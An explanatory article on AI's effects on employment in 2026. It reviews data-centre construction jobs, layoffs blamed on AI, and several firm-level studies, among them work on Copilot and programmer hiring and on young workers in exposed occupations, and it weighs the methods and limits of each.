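Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) affects jobs in two phases. Companies first need workers to build data centres, fill them with chips and connect them to a power supply. Firms that then use the AI systems running there may need less labour per unit of output. Both phases are under way in 2026. The construction jobs are easy to see, but economists disagree about how many jobs the use of AI has eliminated.

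A firm that buys a robot saves the labour itself, but with AI one company often makes the investment while another saves the labour. An insurer, for example, can pay a monthly fee for an AI system that runs in another company's data centre, so its accounts will show little investment. Most studies of AI therefore compare firms that use it with firms that do not.

### Jobs in building data centres

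Companies worldwide are investing more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026). In the United States, yearly investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, a rise equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP.

The bank's economists estimate that the kinds of construction work most exposed to data centres have gained 319,000 jobs since 2022, compared with the trend in construction as a whole. They also counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The construction figure is an estimate of how many extra people are at work now, while the layoffs are a total over three and a half years, and many of the people dismissed in 2023 will have found other work. The difference of 111,000 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the jobs AI has added.

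The construction estimate may also count some workers twice. If 100 electricians move from office buildings to data centres, data-centre work gains 100 jobs and other construction loses 100, so the gap between them widens by 200 although the number of electricians at work has not changed.

Many of these jobs are temporary, like jobs in making other machinery. Keeping 319,000 extra people at work would require the same amount of building every year. Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings, but replacing them takes few builders. Many of the chips come from factories in Asia, so much of the American spending supports jobs abroad.

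For now, construction for artificial intelligence matters to the American labour market. Total employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, while specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs. Makers of metal products, computers and electronics added another 6,500.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons American employers give for job cuts. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. They blamed it for 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

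These figures depend heavily on what companies choose to announce. Employers attributed 38,579 job cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, a thirtyfold drop that changes in the technology's ability to replace workers cannot explain.

Companies also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs or to avoid blaming it. Blaming AI can make a company that is losing customers look modern to its investors, but doing so on an official form brings no such benefit. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of large layoffs whether automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in roughly the first year, and the National Law Review reports that none blamed AI or automation. California passed a similar disclosure law in September 2026, according to the law firm Littler's summary, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law will produce more data, but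 employers will still judge what caused their layoffs.

A company may also dismiss people to pay for AI before AI can do their work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, suggested in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the workers. Such layoffs result from AI investment but are not evidence that AI saves labour.

Causes other than AI are clearly also reducing employment. De Lima, Johnston and Malin at S&P Global found that 83 per cent of the companies in an index of 1,200 large international firms had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. In their survey, the share of large firms that had cut jobs because of AI was only 8 percentage points higher than the share that had added jobs because of it.

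The layoff count can also be too low because it leaves out jobs that companies never fill. The 208,000 announced layoffs come to about 5,000 a month. Using a model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June in the industries that AI affects.

The timing of layoffs may also hide AI's effect on jobs. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in eleven, and found that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. The bank therefore regards the wave of AI layoffs that people expected in 2026 as delayed, according to Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If Briggs is right, a shortage of layoffs in a growing economy is weak evidence of how many jobs AI could replace. Layoffs in a recession would also be hard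 to attribute to AI, since companies would be losing sales at the same time.

### Firms that use AI

Early studies of AI-using firms mostly found no loss of jobs. In France, firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020 had higher employment and sales than others, according to a summary in *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026). Employment was higher at firms that used AI for computer security but slightly lower at those that used it for administration.

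Growing firms are more likely to adopt AI, just as they are more likely to buy robots, so comparing adopters with other firms does not isolate AI's effect. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, addresses this problem with data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. It matches each European firm with similar American firms and uses the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict the European firm's adoption. A Spanish machinery maker might adopt AI because its order book is full, but its order book should not affect how many American machinery makers adopt it.

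By this method, AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent and left employment unchanged in the short run. A firm with 1,000 workers would have lost about 38 jobs if its output had not risen. The economists attribute the productivity gain to more capital per worker, so some of it may come from equipment and software that firms bought alongside AI. Medium-sized and large firms gained most. The method would still mislead if demand for the same products were rising in both the United States and Europe, because that demand would lead American firms to adopt AI and matching European firms to grow.

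*Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, uses a 2025 survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms. Two-thirds of the firms said their staff used AI, but only a quarter had invested in it. Firms that had invested were nearly 2 per cent more likely to be adding staff than similar firms that had not. Firms that used AI intensively were about 4 per cent more likely to be adding staff. Small firms accounted for the difference, and large firms that used AI hired no more and no fewer people than others.

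Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms whose sales were growing at a similar rate, so the extra hiring was not simply a response to extra sales. It may partly reflect the work of introducing AI. Some firms probably needed people to set up the new systems while keeping the old ones running, and those jobs may not last. The purpose of the investment also mattered. The 15 per cent of AI users that wanted to cut labour costs hired less and dismissed more people, while firms that used AI for research and innovation hired more.

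*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, more than 90 per cent of the executives said it had not changed their headcount in the previous three years. The survey offered only broad answers, so an executive whose firm had left two posts in 500 empty might well have chosen "no impact".

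The same executives expected AI to raise output per worker by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. In a firm with 1,000 workers, AI would save the labour of about 14 people, and higher output would restore about half of those jobs. The British executives expected AI to cut employment by 1.4 per cent, and the American executives by 1.2 per cent. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent.

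De Lima and colleagues found that among large firms, the share expecting AI to reduce their workforce in 2026 was 13 percentage points higher than the share expecting it to add jobs. Among small firms, the share expecting AI to add jobs was 3 points higher than the share expecting cuts. A study that counts every firm equally can therefore find that AI creates jobs even while the total number of jobs falls, as happened with automation in Portugal.

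### Slower growth at listed companies

Rice and Guerrini (2026) presented less reassuring results at a Bank of Finland conference in June 2026, in their paper *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*. They used transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, from 13,331 listed companies around the world between 2010 and 2025. Software picked out statements that a company was actually using or investing in AI, and agreed with human readers 87 per cent of the time. Rice and Guerrini counted a company as an adopter once it had made such statements in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector of similar size and growth that had not adopted AI.

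| Adopters' yearly growth compared with similar companies | Before the end of 2022 | From the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.3 points (not clearly different from zero) | −0.7 points |
| Revenue | −1.8 points | +0.7 points (not clearly different from zero) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 points | +1.6 points (borderline) |

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, sales at companies that adopted AI grew about as fast as at similar companies, but their workforces grew more slowly. A workforce of 1,000 that would have grown by 3 per cent a year grows by 2.3 per cent instead, so after three years it has 22 fewer employees than it would have had.

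Rice and Guerrini conclude that AI began to replace labour after ChatGPT. The figures for revenue per employee support a change at that point, since the two estimates are almost three standard errors apart. The employment figures do not support a change, because the gap between −0.3 and −0.7 is smaller than its standard error. Employment at adopters may have been growing slightly more slowly all along.

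Talking about AI is also an imperfect sign of using it, because a company already planning to cut staff may mention AI to explain the cuts. The slowdown over the whole period remained when Rice and Guerrini left out American technology companies, which could have produced the result on their own because many of them hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Mid-sized companies slowed most, by 1.9 points a year, and the effect at the largest companies was not clearly different from zero.

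### A coding assistant and the hiring of programmers

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from programming. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. Their 5,414 multinational firms employ 38 per cent of American programmers, and all of them already stored their code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Dillon works at Microsoft Research. The method relies on the calendar:

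1. Large firms review their contracts with GitHub on a fixed schedule, which they set before Copilot existed.
2. Buying Copilot is easier during a review, because the firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting.
3. Firms that happened to have a review soon after the launch in January 2023 therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier.
4. Raymond and Dillon compared hiring at these firms with hiring at firms still waiting for a review.

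A year after the review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for it, and they hired 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month. The review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect would be concentrated in those firms. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39.

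The firms did not dismiss more people, and their technical headcount did not measurably change within the year. Hiring sixteen fewer people a quarter is a small change for a firm with 8,000 employees. If it continued for five years and nothing else changed, the firm would have 320 fewer jobs, or 4 per cent of its workforce.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent. Firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but chose people with more experience and more advanced degrees. In earlier experiments, AI assistants had sped up novices the most. A tool that helps junior staff most can still reduce demand for them if it lets senior staff do the same work without them.

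Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, and no effect afterwards on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals, so it is unlikely that the reviews simply coincided with budget cuts. But the study does not measure how much software the firms produced, and cannot show whether programmers who were not hired found jobs elsewhere.

Raymond and Dillon also suggest why other studies conflict. Early adopters of Copilot were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot, so simply comparing the two groups makes AI look better for jobs than it is. Comparisons between occupations can have the opposite bias, because programming also had a slump unrelated to AI. At firms that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in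 technical hiring after 2022 to causes other than AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Economists can use payroll records to study occupations other than programming. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees from the payroll company ADP, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks AI language models could help with. Software developers and customer service agents ranked high.

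Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. This left employment in the exposed group 19 per cent below what it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as the others, a gap that was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and pay hardly responded.

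The shortfall came from less hiring, not from more dismissals. Firms cut hiring first because some staff leave every year. If 10 per cent of a firm's staff leave each year and AI lets it manage with 5 per cent fewer people, it can halve its hiring for a year without dismissing anyone. The people who would have applied for those jobs lose out.

The shortfall is only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, because young workers make up less than a tenth of the workers and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth. The number of jobs lost may be smaller still, since a graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other.

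The link to AI is plausible but unproven, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say. In its favour, the fall in youth employment was largest in occupations where people used Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, to do tasks for them. Where they mostly used it to help with their own work, youth employment held up or grew. Leaving out technology firms or allowing for rising interest rates did not remove the gap.

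Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 18 percentage points. Among occupations with a similar share of graduates, the gap was 9 points and only borderline significant. Either demand for young graduates fell for other reasons, or AI is particularly good at the kind of knowledge that people acquire in college. The exposed occupations had begun to diverge from the others before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

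Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked whether the Danish firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. They ruled out an average effect of more than 2 per cent on the earnings or hours of workers who used chatbots.

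This is good evidence that something other than AI contributed to the fall in Denmark. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because the two groups of workplaces were not very different. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used them at work.

Of the Danish workers who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced. These new tasks are small examples of the work that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, makes up for work lost to automation.

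In 2025, 35 per cent of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15 per cent. Researchers there compared people aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT and found no displacement, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). British evidence is closer to the American evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found British firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, especially for junior posts.

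### How AI may differ from robots

An industrial robot usually does one physical job at one place on a production line, whereas the same AI system can draft a letter, write a program and answer a customer. A welder replaced by a robot could move to factory work that robots could not do, as many German workers did, but an office worker may find that AI can also do much of the work in other office jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour fell in tasks exposed to AI. Their model predicts less harm to an occupation when the exposure falls on a few of its tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the rest.

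AI may also be much cheaper to use than a robot. In the earlier example, machines took over a tenth of a firm's tasks at a saving of 30 per cent, and the firm gained jobs only if the elasticity of demand was above 5.6. If AI did the same tasks at a saving of 90 per cent, the firm would gain jobs at any elasticity above about 1.9. At an elasticity of 2, the firm would lose 6.4 per cent of its jobs with the robot but gain 0.8 per cent with AI. The saving shrinks if people have to check everything the AI produces, and customers benefit only if competition forces the firm to cut its prices.

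Demand for the output matters just as much and varies widely between kinds of office work. Companies might want far more software if it were cheaper, but few people would call customer service more often. Freelance markets give an early indication because clients there buy single tasks and can switch to AI at once. After the release of ChatGPT, demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Building AI requires machine learning programming, so the increase may not extend to other kinds of programming.

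Firms can also adopt AI faster than robots. Factories took decades to install 5 million robots, each of which needed engineers to fit it into a production line, whereas a firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, according to Yotzov and colleagues. But using AI is easier than reorganising work around it, and the executives in their survey used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

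If AI's effects arrived faster than staff leave voluntarily, firms could not adjust through reduced hiring alone. A firm that loses 10 per cent of its staff a year but needs 15 per cent fewer would have to dismiss people. AI systems also improve after a firm adopts them, while an installed robot's abilities stay mostly the same. One European study found that the effects of robots differed between early and later stages of adoption, and with AI those stages could follow each other much more quickly. Models of near-complete automation describe a possible outcome, but the evidence so far covers only the early stages.

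### Studies from before the models of 2026

| Study | Place | Data end | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI adoption, productivity and employment* | European Union | 2024 | No change at adopting firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | December 2024 | No effect above 2% on users' hours |
| Raymond and Dillon | Multinational firms | June 2025 | 29% fewer technical hires, headcount unchanged |
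| Lebastard and Sondermann | Euro area | Late 2025 | Investing firms slightly more likely to hire |
| Rice and Guerrini | Listed companies worldwide | End of 2025 | Growth 0.7 points a year slower |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, Germany and Australia | January 2026 | No effect reported by over 90% of firms |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US | June 2026 | No general loss, 19% shortfall for ages 22–25 in exposed occupations |

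Only the ADP payroll records run well into 2026. The Danish results describe chatbots from 2023 and 2024, and most of the data behind the European productivity estimate predate wide use of ChatGPT. Raymond and Dillon studied an assistant that completed lines of code and answered questions, while the AI agents of 2026 can write and test whole programs. The business versions of the main competing tools appeared only after their data ended.

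The estimates that found no job losses are therefore poor predictions for 2027. Newer models will not necessarily reduce employment, however, because they could also raise output by more. In early 2025 British executives expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.8 per cent over three years, and by the following winter they expected a cut of 1.4 per cent.
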